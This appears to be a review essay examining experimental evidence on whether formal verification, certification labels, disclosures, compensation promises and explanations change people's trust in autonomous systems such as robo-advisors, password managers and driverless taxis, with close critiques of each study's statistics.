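Asking people whether they understand a guarantee is less reliable than testing them. *Don't Look at the Data!* (2023) reports that users said they understood explanations of differential privacy, but objective measures showed that few did. According to *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), calling the method "the gold standard" reassures people without explaining what protection they get. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, defines an assurance as any property or behaviour of a system that raises or lowers a user's trust. By that definition, a guarantee that nobody understands is still an assurance if it makes people trust the system more.

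The taxi's guarantee may be easier to understand than differential privacy because people can picture a car accelerating. But they may also overestimate how much it covers. In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes, 2025), 3 of the 10 users thought a whole password manager was verified when only parts of it carried the label.

There seems to be no published test of whether passengers can distinguish a guarantee about what a car detects from one about what is on the road. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned study that could be adapted to test this. Software engineers and language models will answer comprehension questions about formal specifications, including trap questions that cannot be answered from the specification. One specification will contain a deliberately wrong clause, to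 catch readers who answer from memory. For the taxi, a trap question could be whether the guarantee covers a car that the sensors have missed.

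## Do people trust a system more when told that its behaviour has been proved?

Even a guarantee that few people understand could make people more willing to trust a system. Researchers have tested this only a few times, with conflicting results. Most people say they would prefer a system whose behaviour has been proved, but when researchers tell only one of two groups about a proof, both groups trust the system about equally.

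### An experiment with a robo-advisor

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test so far of Winikoff's question about guarantees. The researchers recruited 520 people in Germany through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and wanted to invest some of it through an online bank.

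The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four advisers. Three were versions of a robo-adviser called FinBot, which would invest the money by itself. One came with no assurance, one with a certificate from TÜV (a well-known German testing organisation), and one with a mathematical proof of its "correct functioning". The fourth adviser was a certified human banker called Holger Müller.

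The proof was supposed to show that FinBot respects its customers' attitudes to risk. Tausch and colleagues give a formula for this, part of which says that for every possible customer x,

RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(portfolio for x).

This promises a cautious customer a cautious portfolio. It does not promise her a profit.

Participants answered questions about their finances and preferences, looked at a proposed portfolio and decided how much of the €100,000 to hand over. The rest would stay in an account where inflation would reduce its value. They then rated their trust in the adviser.

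| | FinBot, no assurance | FinBot, certified | FinBot, verified | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 129 | 130 | 133 | 128 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Mistrust (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 3.93 | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Perceived understanding (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
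| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

The three FinBots did not differ significantly in trust (p = .52) or in the money people gave them (p = .538). If the assurances had no effect, differences at least this large would still occur by chance more than half the time.

A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. For trust, the published figures give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.34 to +0.10 points for the proof's effect compared with no assurance, so an increase of more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale is unlikely. Investments varied much more, with a standard deviation of about €31,000. The 95% confidence interval for the proof's effect on mean investment is roughly −€3,200 to +€11,900, so it could have had a fairly large effect that the study was unable to detect.

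The difference in medians exaggerates how much the groups differed. Participants could type any amount, but their answers clustered at round numbers such as €20,000, €50,000 and €80,000, so a few people could move the median a long way, from one popular number towards the next. The verified group had more people who invested everything than the group with no assurance (12.8% against 9.3%), but it also had more who invested nothing (7.5% against 5.4%). Tausch and colleagues found no significant difference in a second test either (p = .417). This test compares the rank order of the investments, so clustering affects it less. The ranks imply that if you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one with the verified FinBot would have invested more about 55% of the time, counting ties as half.

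The experiment does not show that verification is "decisive for investment behavior", the question posed in the paper's subtitle. Tausch and colleagues call the difference in investment "descriptive", which is fair, but they then ask why the proof affected behaviour and not trust, and suggest that assurances may influence people unconsciously. Such an explanation is unnecessary until someone has shown that the proof affected behaviour.

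They also report that people invested significantly more with the human than with the three FinBots combined (p = .017). But the statistics they give fit a comparison of the human with the unassured FinBot alone, not with all three. Mean investment with the human was about €8,000 higher than with the unassured FinBot and about €5,600 higher than with the three combined.

### What the proof did change

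People with the verified FinBot felt that they understood their adviser better than people with the unassured one did (p < .001). Both groups rated statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works". Tausch and colleagues interpret the higher ratings as a sign of a clearer mental model, and suggest that verification might save people some of the time it takes to learn how a system behaves.

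The ratings could also be a warning sign. Nobody tested whether these participants understood FinBot any better, and they may have been wrong to think they did, as with differential privacy. The text about the proof contained little about how FinBot chose investments. A commuter who reads that mathematicians have verified her taxi, and feels that she now knows how it works, may stop wondering how it handles snow.

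### Why the proof may have had so little effect

Participants in the proof condition read that there were "formal guarantees" for FinBot's correct functioning, but the same text added, "However, this does not ensure standards and appropriate processes in the work of FinBot." The certified version had the opposite warning, that certification did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly. The version with no assurance seems to have had no warning either. The experiment therefore compared an assurance plus a caveat with neither, and the caveat may have cancelled some of the assurance's benefit. An honest firm would also have to include caveats, so the result may be a fair guide to what a carefully worded guarantee can achieve, though it is less informative about advertising slogans.

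The portfolio may also have caused a problem, because everyone saw the same mixture of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies, whatever they had said about risk. A cautious participant with the verified FinBot could reasonably have wondered why it was offering her cryptocurrency if it had been proved to respect her preferences.

Some participants may not have taken in the proof. The attention check asked who had put together and managed their portfolio, so a person could pass it without noticing any assurance. The material didn't explain formal verification at length, and Tausch and colleagues consider limited understanding a likely reason for the result. They also point out that nobody could gain or lose real money. They plan a follow-up with financial incentives, a fuller explanation of verification and a less erratic measure of investment.

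The lack of real stakes can't be the whole explanation, because changing something that participants cared about had large effects in the same imaginary situation.

### After the money was lost

Tausch and colleagues next told participants what had happened over an imaginary five years. Half were told that the adviser had gained 10% a year, which would turn €100 into about €161. The other half were told that it had lost 3% a year, which would leave about €86. Both groups were told that the market and the adviser's strategy had caused the result.

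Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss. On a seven-point scale, dependability ratings averaged 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. Tausch and colleagues find this worrying because luck plays a large part in investment and a proof is better evidence of quality than one result. Their concern is reasonable, but the message partly blamed the strategy for the loss, so participants had some grounds for trusting the adviser less.

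The researchers had predicted that a proof would make disappointment worse. People often assume an assurance covers more than it does, so they may feel let down by a failure it didn't rule out. If so, trust should have fallen most among people who had the verified FinBot.

Trust fell after a loss, and the size of the fall differed somewhat between the four advisers (p = .038). But no two advisers differed significantly in pairwise comparisons. The human adviser, whom people had trusted most at the start, seemed to lose the most trust. Mistrust and dependability showed no such differences. So there is no sign that the proof made people react worse to a loss, although only 73 people had both a verified FinBot and a loss.

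It was also an easy test. A backlash is most likely when an assurance has raised people's hopes, and this one had not raised their trust. The loss did not break the guarantee either, because FinBot could respect a customer's attitude to risk and still lose her money. A harder test would be one in which the system appeared to do what the proof had ruled out, such as a taxi accelerating towards a car that its sensors had missed.

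### What users say they want

Studies by Carreira and colleagues of password managers, which are programs that generate and store passwords, seem to suggest the opposite. The researchers first interviewed 15 acquaintances and people in their wider network, mainly to prepare a larger survey. Ten of the 15 used a version of an existing product, Bitwarden, with a green icon beside features that could in principle be verified. Interviewees said that they trusted a verified password manager more than an unverified one. When explaining the icon, five of the ten mentioned formal verification, and the other five thought it meant something about security, such as that their passwords were safe.

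The survey asked 200 people (average age 26) what would make them more willing to use a password manager. It avoided the term "formal verification" and described a product that is "mathematically correct, that is, its features are as trustworthy as a mathematical proof".

| "I would be more willing to use a password manager that is..." | Agreed or strongly agreed |
| --- | --- |
| easy for beginners to use | 87.0% |
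| mathematically correct | 86.5% |
| made by a trustworthy and familiar company | 81.5% |
| free | 78.0% |
| certified by the Password Manager Security Group | 76.5% |
| supplied with tutorials or help pages | 73.5% |
| inexpensive | 69.0% |

Carreira and colleagues found that mathematical correctness persuaded 173 of 200 people (86.5%). However, 153 agreed to an item about the Password Manager Security Group, a body the researchers had invented to test whether people would agree to anything that sounded good. Pairwise tests found no significant difference between most of the items on the list. The 86.5% figure therefore shows that people regard a proof as a good thing, but much of it may reflect a general tendency to agree to anything that sounds good.

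The survey also asked people for their reasons. Sixty-seven mentioned mathematics, and one wrote that "mathematics doesn't lie". More than half mentioned security. Carreira and colleagues warn developers not to encourage the association with security too much, because a verified program is not necessarily secure.

In the last part of the survey, participants read about failures that verification could help to prevent and said whether each would make them stop using a password manager. Almost all (96%) said they would stop if an attacker got into the store of passwords, and 54.5% said they would if the program ignored a request to include numbers in a new password. Carreira and colleagues conclude that users value the guarantees that verification provides. The answers show which failures people mind most, and so which properties are worth proving, but not that a proof would convince anyone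 that those failures won't happen.

### Assurances from robots

The question matters more when a machine asks a person to do something. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) studied requests from robots that people had never encountered. In one scenario, a fire alarm sounds and a robot asks the person to follow it to the assembly point. In another, a robot asks the person to place identification on its back. In the last, a robot asks the person to unplug the internet cable of a cleaning robot that has supposedly malfunctioned.

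Fifty people ranked six ways the robot could try to persuade them: repeat the instruction, cite a statistic, give a colleague's example, offer background information, use a visual aid such as a notice on the wall, or give a proof-like assurance, for instance that unplugging the cable was guaranteed to fix the fault. A different group of 50 said whether they would comply, and then whether they would if they knew that a specialist, such as a fire marshal or security guard, had deployed the robot.

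| | Ranked repetition highest | Ranked the proof-like assurance highest | Would comply | Would comply if a specialist had deployed the robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire | 12 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 94% | 96% |
| Identification | 5 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 26% | 38% |
| Cable | 14 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 32% | 44% |

Few people ranked the proof-like assurance first. It still had the highest average rank in the fire scenario because many people placed it fairly high, but all the averages were close. Participants wanted the robot to be brief, especially in an emergency. When the robot asked for identification, the favourite was background information about why it was asking, which 15 people ranked first.

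These assurances differ from a guarantee in Winikoff's sense, which concerns the machine's behaviour. They came from the robot itself and concerned the result of the person's own action. A robot's claim that its request is guaranteed to be right is only as trustworthy as the robot, as one participant recognised when told about the specialist: "the robot could be lying".

The responsible specialist seems to have helped more, at least where people had doubts. In both the identification and the cable scenarios, six more people out of 50 said they would comply. Weerawardhana and colleagues write that in every scenario the specialist persuaded more than 20% of those who had refused, but the net change was 16% of that group for identification and 18% for the cable. They don't report testing whether the specialist's effect could be due to chance. Each person also answered both questions in a row,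 which made it fairly obvious that the specialist was meant to matter.

In the fire, nearly everyone would follow the robot with or without an assurance. Several said they didn't know where else to go. Weerawardhana and colleagues conclude that compliance in an emergency is poor evidence of trust, because people who see no alternative aren't really choosing to comply.

All these answers are about what people think they would do, and they may depend heavily on how the researchers present the situation. In a separate study, 46 people at a university watched videos of two robots making the same requests. Of these, 88% said they would unplug the cable for a small box on wheels and 66% for a robot with a partly human shape, compared with 32% in the online group. The two groups came from different places, so the videos may not have caused the gap, but it is far larger than the specialist's effect.

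### An aircraft with a mathematical safety mechanism

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they tell some people that a vehicle's behaviour has been proved and leave others uninformed. The closest is a Georgia Tech flight-simulator study by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, which varied whether an automated pilot had a mathematically assured safety mechanism, but not what people were told about a proof.

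The 28 participants sat in a simulated cabin and identified ships along a coast while the automated pilot flew. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within their range. With the basic pilot, participants had to redirect the aircraft around these danger zones themselves. The more advanced pilot avoided these zones on its own, using a method called control barrier functions.

Let h be the aircraft's safety margin, which is zero at the edge of a danger zone and positive outside it. The controller allows only manoeuvres that satisfy

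rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that equals zero when h is zero. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink. Suppose α(h) is a tenth of h per second. With a margin of 1,000 metres, the aircraft may lose up to 100 metres of it in a second. With 100 metres left it may lose only 10, and at the edge of the zone it may lose nothing. An aircraft that starts outside the zone therefore never enters it.

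The proof assumes that the controller can always find a manoeuvre that satisfies the condition. There may be none when danger zones overlap or ships close in from several sides. This happened a few times in the harder scenarios, and the automated pilot gave no warning and flew on into the danger zone. *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, a companion paper by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, reports that the harder scenarios had 20 ships moving at 15 knots, while the easier ones had ten moving at 5 knots.

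The mechanism reduced damage overall, and most of the benefit came in the harder scenarios, when participants were too busy to watch the aircraft closely. But when it failed, some participants did not take over in time, which Agbeyibor and colleagues describe as over-reliance. In interviews afterwards, participants who had experienced a failure said they trusted the pilot less. Most participants would trust such a pilot in real life with general navigation, but not with precise flying near enemy ships.

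That distinction is sensible because the mechanism was least dependable when ships crowded together. Participants seem to have learned it from the aircraft's behaviour. They could have learned the same thing from an assurance before they took any damage, but only if it had included the assumption and an explanation of when it might not hold.

### Why the findings differ

The robo-advisor and password-manager studies differ most in what they let people compare. Each of Tausch and colleagues' participants saw one adviser, and nobody with the unassured FinBot had any reason to think that a proof was missing. Carreira and colleagues told everyone about mathematical correctness and asked whether they would like it. If a commuter's app offers her one taxi and says that its software is formally verified, she may barely notice. If it offers two otherwise identical taxis and says this about only one,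 she will probably choose the verified one, even if she knows little about proofs. Both situations occur in real life, so both designs are reasonable. But only separate groups can show whether a guarantee makes people more willing to ride when nothing draws their attention to the alternative.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in *In seal we trust?* that labels for AI systems generally did not raise people's trust. Yet when people were asked what they wanted from such labels, verification was the most popular answer, even though they understood verification labels the least.

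The wording also contributed to the difference in results. The phrase "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof" includes the conclusion that the system is trustworthy, and it is hard to deny that one would be more willing to use a trustworthy system. The FinBot text left people to draw their own conclusion and then warned them about what the proof did not cover.

The difference between stated preferences and choices probably explains less than one might expect. Investing in FinBot, even hypothetically, meant giving up a safer use of the money, while agreeing with a survey item required no sacrifice. But if that were the main reason, the proof should have raised people's trust ratings, which required no sacrifice either, and it did not raise them.

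People may also need to see for themselves that a proof covers what they care about. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a program that translates students' mathematical arguments into a formal language and checks them. A few students trusted a "verified" mark at once, but students who doubted a proof did not immediately become more confident when the program marked the whole proof as verified. One, who had rated their confidence at 2 out of 5, was only surprised. Students' confidence grew as they confirmed that each step the program had checked was what they had meant. A taxi passenger can't go through a proof like this, but a firm could show her exactly what property was proved and a few situations in which it does and does not apply.

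This could matter more for agents that act than for products that store things. A password manager's worst failure is leaking passwords, and a proof can directly address at least part of that fear. FinBot's customers presumably wanted to make money, and a proof that it respected their preferences could not guarantee that. A taxi is somewhere in between, because Winikoff's example of a guarantee covers only some causes of the crash that passengers fear. If relevance is what counts, a proof about collisions should raise willingness to ride more than an equally rigorous proof that the taxi always takes the cheapest route. Nobody seems to have tested this by offering people proofs of different properties of the same system.

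## Do certificates and promises of compensation raise trust?

A certificate is a third party's statement that a system, or the way its makers developed it, met a standard. A commuter who can't follow a proof may still recognise the name of a testing organisation on a taxi's door. A promise of compensation requires even less of her, because she only has to believe that somebody will pay if the taxi hurts her. Several experiments have found that people say they trust a certified system more, but others have found no effect, and very few have tested promises of compensation.

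### How a certificate could persuade someone who cannot check

Economists would treat a certificate as a costly signal. Suppose it brings a taxi firm extra custom worth G, and that getting it costs a safe firm C₁ and a dangerous firm C₂. Only safe firms will apply if

C₁ < G < C₂.

The costs can differ because a dangerous firm would have to repair its taxis to pass an audit. If the audit is a formality, both costs fall below G, so both firms get the certificate and the commuter learns nothing from it.

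A certificate issued with little checking can even be a sign that its holder is less trustworthy. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman argues that this happened with website seals, because issuers did little checking and operators of untrustworthy sites were keener to have a seal. For his post *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, he compared more than 500,000 popular sites with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service on whose advisory board he sat. Of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Most sealed sites were therefore trustworthy, but a shopper would have been safer choosing sites without the seal.

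A certificate may also work as a mental shortcut. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes a label as a cue that triggers such a shortcut, and the certifier as a "trust surrogate". The commuter trusts the testing organisation because she can't assess the taxi herself. There is some evidence that this happens even when a certificate is easy to get. Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008) describes a 2003 study that showed consumers three real privacy seals and a fake one made from clip art. The study found that 15% recognised the fake as legitimate, while 8% recognised the real WebTrust seal, 29% BBB Online and 42% TRUSTe. Galexia quotes the conclusion that any official-looking graphic would persuade people equally well, but this goes too far, because nearly three times as many people recognised TRUSTe as recognised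 the fake.

Customers may not learn much even from real seals. *Signals of Trustworthiness in E-Commerce* reports that people remembered seals on a shopping site poorly and had incomplete, largely inaccurate ideas of what the seals assured. A shopper who doesn't know what a seal assures can hardly judge how hard it would be for a dishonest firm to earn it.

A certificate may also reassure people because it makes someone answerable. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people, who thought a label could help hold certified companies to account and wanted the auditor to have no financial ties to the company. People have little reason to trust a certificate from an organization that loses nothing when it is wrong, even if they know its name.

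### Experiments in which labels raised trust

Scharowski and colleagues also surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the census for age and gender. Each person chose one low-stakes use of AI (recommending music, planning a route or comparing prices) and one high-stakes use (diagnosing an illness, screening job applicants or approving loans). They rated how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate, and rated both systems again as if each had received it.

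| Average rating (0 to 100) | Before | With the label | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust, high stakes | 49.37 | 58.49 | +9.12 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.89 | 61.30 | +8.41 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.72 | 73.29 | +6.57 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.54 | 76.15 | +4.60 |

All four increases were statistically significant (p < .001). But nobody rated the systems twice without seeing the label, so the survey can't show how much of the increase the label caused. Between the two sets of ratings, participants also said whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Most (70.9%) said it would, and some may then have raised their ratings to match that answer.

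Scharowski and colleagues conclude that the label had more effect when the stakes were high. The difference is clearer for willingness to use than for trust. The average change in trust, divided by its standard deviation, was 0.51 for high stakes and 0.50 for low, while the same measure for willingness was 0.48 and 0.27. The low-stakes ratings also started higher, so they had less room to rise.

Participants may not have known what the label certified. The Digital Trust Label has 35 criteria, grouped under security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Its reliability criteria include keeping the service running, which is different from making good decisions. A commuter who saw "reliability" on a taxi's certificate would probably think it meant safe driving. Only 2 of the 12 interviewees said that "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. Some also worried that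 a label without accuracy figures could encourage blind trust.

A better test gives the label to some people and not to others, as *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) did in three experiments. The first two used an imaginary system called MyJob, which decides whether a job applicant gets an interview. The label was either a simple "trustworthy AI" badge or a detailed one listing seven requirements from a European Commission expert group. The third experiment used the detailed label and added a low-stakes system that recommends music. Participants rated their cognitive trust (whether the system is competent), affective trust (whether it cares about them and has integrity) and intention to use it, all on seven-point scales.

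| Effect of the label, in points | Participants in the experiment | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, simple label | 128 | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| Experiment 2, simple label | 232 | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| Experiment 2, detailed label | 232 | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| Experiment 3, low stakes | 846 | +0.77 | +0.99 | +0.55 |
| Experiment 3, high stakes | 846 | +0.81 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

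The label raised trust in every experiment, but by very different amounts. The first two experiments used the same simple label, the same imaginary system and similar samples of mostly young people living in Germany, yet the effect on cognitive trust was twice as large in the second. The third experiment, with a representative British sample, is probably the best guide. It found no significant difference between high and low stakes. For cognitive trust, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.29 to +0.36 points, so a large difference is unlikely.

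These effects are still large for a label, and the wording may explain part of them. In the third experiment, participants read that a label indicates that a system "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy", and that experts had verified this. Their later trust ratings partly show that they believed what they read, much as in the password-manager survey. The comparison group read that their system "has not received a certification label", so some of the gap could come from suspicion of the unlabelled system. Commuters, by contrast, are not usually told when a taxi has no certificate.

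De Almeida and colleagues also report that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. If certification is voluntary, this could hurt a safe new taxi firm that has not applied yet. But the finding needs a closer test, because the two systems appeared in random order and half of these participants seem to have rated the unlabelled one first.

A pass-or-fail certificate cannot mark a system as bad, but a traffic-light label can. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with such a label. Green meant that the product met the European criteria for trustworthy AI to a high degree, yellow to an intermediate degree and red to a low degree. Trust, acceptance, intention to use and the amount people would pay all rose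 from red to green. Advertising slogans made no difference to trust.

The evidence that the colours affected trust is overwhelming. The data are about 10²³¹ times more likely if the label affects trust than if it doesn't (the Bayes factor), but this doesn't measure the size of the effect. Each participant rated 16 products in a row, and the traffic light was the only serious information about any of them, so it would have been strange to ignore it.

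Pfeuffer also found that people rated products without a label about as highly as products with a yellow light. A firm that expects a red light is therefore better off showing no label, so customers will rarely see red lights if labels are voluntary. A compulsory label could lower trust in bad taxis as well as raise it in good ones, which is what calibration requires. But Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random to fictional products, so her experiment shows that people follow such a label but does not show that they would be right to do so.

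### Experiments in which labels made little difference

Other researchers have found weaker effects or none, as with the certified robo-adviser. Wischnewski and colleagues also found that seals generally made no difference, but participants trusted an AI system more when they trusted the institution that had issued the seal. This fits the idea of a trust surrogate, because a certifier can add no more trust in the taxi than people already have in the certifier.

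Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, reached a similar conclusion from two conjoint experiments, in which people judge bundles of features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. The choice of certifying organisation mattered most to their 203 German participants. The criteria and frequency of certification mattered moderately, and self-certification by a company hardly mattered. For high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the AI application itself more than one for the development process or the company's management. A taxi firm would therefore gain more trust by having its driving software certified than by having its safety department certified.

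The importance of the certifier may help explain why the findings conflict. In De Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, people were told that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a check by experts. The robo-adviser's certificate also came from a credible body, but it carried a caveat. People may respond to a certificate mainly when they read that competent people have checked what they care about, and respond less when they read what the check left out. No experiment seems to have varied the certifier and the caveat together, so this remains a guess.

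In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025), Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then asked them about three situations involving AI that assists drivers and about their attitudes to the technology. The choice of word made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI, how confident they would feel driving with it, or how much they accepted it overall. Everyone read one set of guidelines or the other, so the experiment can't show whether a label is better than none.

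On two of the eight attitude items, people who had read about "trustworthy" AI did respond more positively. They agreed more that learning to use it would be easy (p = .048) and that it cares about our well-being (p = .003). With eight items tested, the first result could easily be chance. The second is stronger, but the guidelines had told this group that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so they may have been repeating what they had read. They were no more inclined to use the technology and did not think it more competent. If the word makes passengers feel cared for but doesn't change how well they think a taxi drives, it is of doubtful value to a taxi firm and could mislead passengers.

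### After people have used the system

All these experiments measured first impressions. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI of an academic study with the same title, covers 644 people who used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and expected to be slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). Afterwards, certification no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability had the strongest influence on both. The figures are second-hand, but the pattern is plausible because people who have seen a system work have less need for someone else's opinion of it.

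An unreliable system violated people's expectations more when it had been certified, and this reduced their trust. The robo-adviser experiment found no such backlash, but its proof had not raised trust initially. A certificate that succeeds in attracting customers may therefore do an unreliable taxi firm more harm later.

OwnYourAI also reports that certification improved "appropriate reliance", especially on unreliable systems, because people followed correct advice more often. The summary gives no figure for how often they followed wrong advice, so it is unclear whether their judgement improved. If the certificate only made people more compliant, they would have followed more wrong advice too.

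A passenger's experience is also a poor substitute for a certificate when failures are rare. She may ride in a taxi for years without seeing how it handles a child running into the road. If she bases her trust on what she has seen, she will trust dangerous firms as well as safe ones.

### Telling people how good each system is

A certificate reduces what an auditor knows to a badge. A regulator could instead require firms to disclose how well their systems perform. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure with 330 people whose pay depended on their choices in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* "Lemons" is the economics term for products with faults the buyer can't see.

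Participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or a mark on the skin was cancerous. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, and they earned about ten US cents if the answer was right. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right only 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. The ten systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

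Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw a test score for accuracy, but a third of the lemons also scored well. The score could still be very useful, as the market with six lemons shows. Four systems were good and two lemons had high scores, so a high-scoring system was good with probability 4/6. The chances of a right answer were:

- any system, chosen at random: 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.45
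- a high-scoring system: 4/6 × 0.90 + 2/6 × 0.15 = 0.65

Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so the score should have made delegation worthwhile when it otherwise was not. With nine lemons it could not, because only one in four high-scoring systems was good.

Showing the score did not significantly change how often people delegated in any of the markets, but it did lead them to avoid lemons more often. For every ten decisions, they got about 1.2 more right in the market with three lemons and 0.8 more in the market with six. The gain in the market with nine lemons was not significant.

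The disclosure that Erlei and colleagues studied helped people rely on better AI systems. It did not increase how much they relied on AI overall, so measuring only the amount of reliance would have missed this benefit. A commuter choosing between a safe taxi firm and a dangerous one needs the same kind of help.

Another group of 30 people, in the market with nine lemons, saw both the accuracy score and the quality of each system's training data, which together identified the one good system with certainty. They delegated more than people who saw only names, and earned far more, but they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions. Anyone who expected to be right less than 90% of the time would have earned more by delegating everything. Keeping decisions for themselves cost people about 147 coins each on average, the value of nearly five correct answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence,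 a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but their data can't distinguish between them. Complete and truthful information was not enough to make people rely fully on the good system.

Experience did not make up for missing information either. Participants found out after each decision whether the answer was right, yet their estimates of the number of lemons hardly improved. They overestimated the number in the market with three lemons, and so delegated too little, and underestimated it in the markets with six or nine, and so delegated too much.

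### Promises of compensation

Winikoff considered recourse necessary for appropriate trust, but no published experiment seems to have compared trust in an autonomous system between people who were promised compensation and people who weren't. The closest evidence concerns liability, meaning who has to pay after an accident. In a choice experiment in China, people chose between options that differed in price and other features, and researchers inferred from their choices that removing the driver's liability was worth 28,880 yuan to them.

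That sum shows that liability matters to people, but it does not measure trust and could even rise with distrust. Suppose a car's owner would owe one million yuan after a serious crash and cares only about the average cost. She would pay up to 28,880 yuan to escape liability if she put the chance of such a crash at about 2.9%, but only 10,000 if she trusted the car more and put the chance at 1%. Removing her liability protects her from other people's claims, whereas recourse would pay her if she were injured. Recourse is what matters to a passenger in a driverless taxi, who would not be liable as its driver anyway.

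Compensation could make that commuter more willing to ride without changing her trust at all. Let b be what the ride is worth to her compared with taking the bus, p the chance she sees of being injured, L her loss if she is, and K the compensation she expects. Leaving aside any special dislike of risk, she will ride if

b > p × (L − K).

A larger K makes the right-hand side smaller but doesn't change p, her view of the taxi. Compensation should therefore increase her willingness to use the taxi more when the possible loss is one that money can repair, such as a ruined laptop, than when it is a permanent injury.

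The promise could also lower p if the commuter reads it as a sign that the firm is safe. Suppose a safe firm injures one passenger in a million rides, a dangerous firm injures one in 50,000, and each considers promising €100,000 per injury. Keeping the promise would cost the safe firm 10 cents a ride and the dangerous firm €2. If passengers will pay €1 more to ride with a firm that makes the promise, only the safe firm profits from making it. The promise then works as a costly signal of safety, without an auditor having to inspect anything. However, the commuter still has to believe that the firm will pay, and won't go bankrupt or fight her in court.

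A national insurance scheme like New Zealand's would relieve her of that worry because it would compensate her no matter which firm had injured her. For the same reason, she couldn't use it to judge which firm was safer. If the scheme made people more willing to ride, it would make them more willing to ride with the dangerous firm as well as the safe one.

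## Do explanations make people more willing to trust?

A certificate or a promise of compensation is the same on every ride, but an explanation can change with each manoeuvre. Explanations could therefore help a commuter notice when her taxi is making a mistake, but they could also make her feel better about every manoeuvre, including the mistakes. Winikoff considered explanations necessary for appropriate trust. His 2026 experiment compared people who received explanations from an autonomous system with people who received none.

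### How an agent can explain itself

Winikoff's method suits programs whose goals and plans a programmer has written out as a tree. The main goal is at the top, the branches are ways of achieving it, and the actions are at the ends. His example is an agent whose goal is to get coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen with its own or a colleague's staff card. It can also get decent free coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or buy good coffee at a shop if it has money.

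Suppose the agent fetched its own card and went to the kitchen. It could have borrowed a colleague's card, it had money, and Ann was out. When someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?", the program starts at that action and works up the tree. It collects the goals the action served (desires), the conditions that made the action possible or ruled out an alternative (beliefs) and, wherever the agent had a real choice, its preference for the option it took (valuings). People explain their own choices in the same terms. The program leaves out the goal of getting coffee, because the goal of getting kitchen coffee already implies it. The full answer has six factors.

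| Factor in the full answer | Type | Still needed if the question is "instead of a colleague's card?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
| I had my own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| I prefer my own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
| I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |

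People who ask "why?" often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers "Why did you do this instead of that?" If the alternative is to borrow a card, four of the six factors don't help, because they would also have been true if the agent had borrowed one. The program drops the factors above the point in the tree where the two options split, which leaves two. Similarly, a commuter who asks why her taxi left the motorway instead of staying on it needs to hear about the traffic jam, but not that the taxi is taking her to work, which she already knows.

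If the person doesn't name an alternative, the program checks every option it could have taken at that point and keeps any factor that matters for at least one of them. Winikoff also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant.

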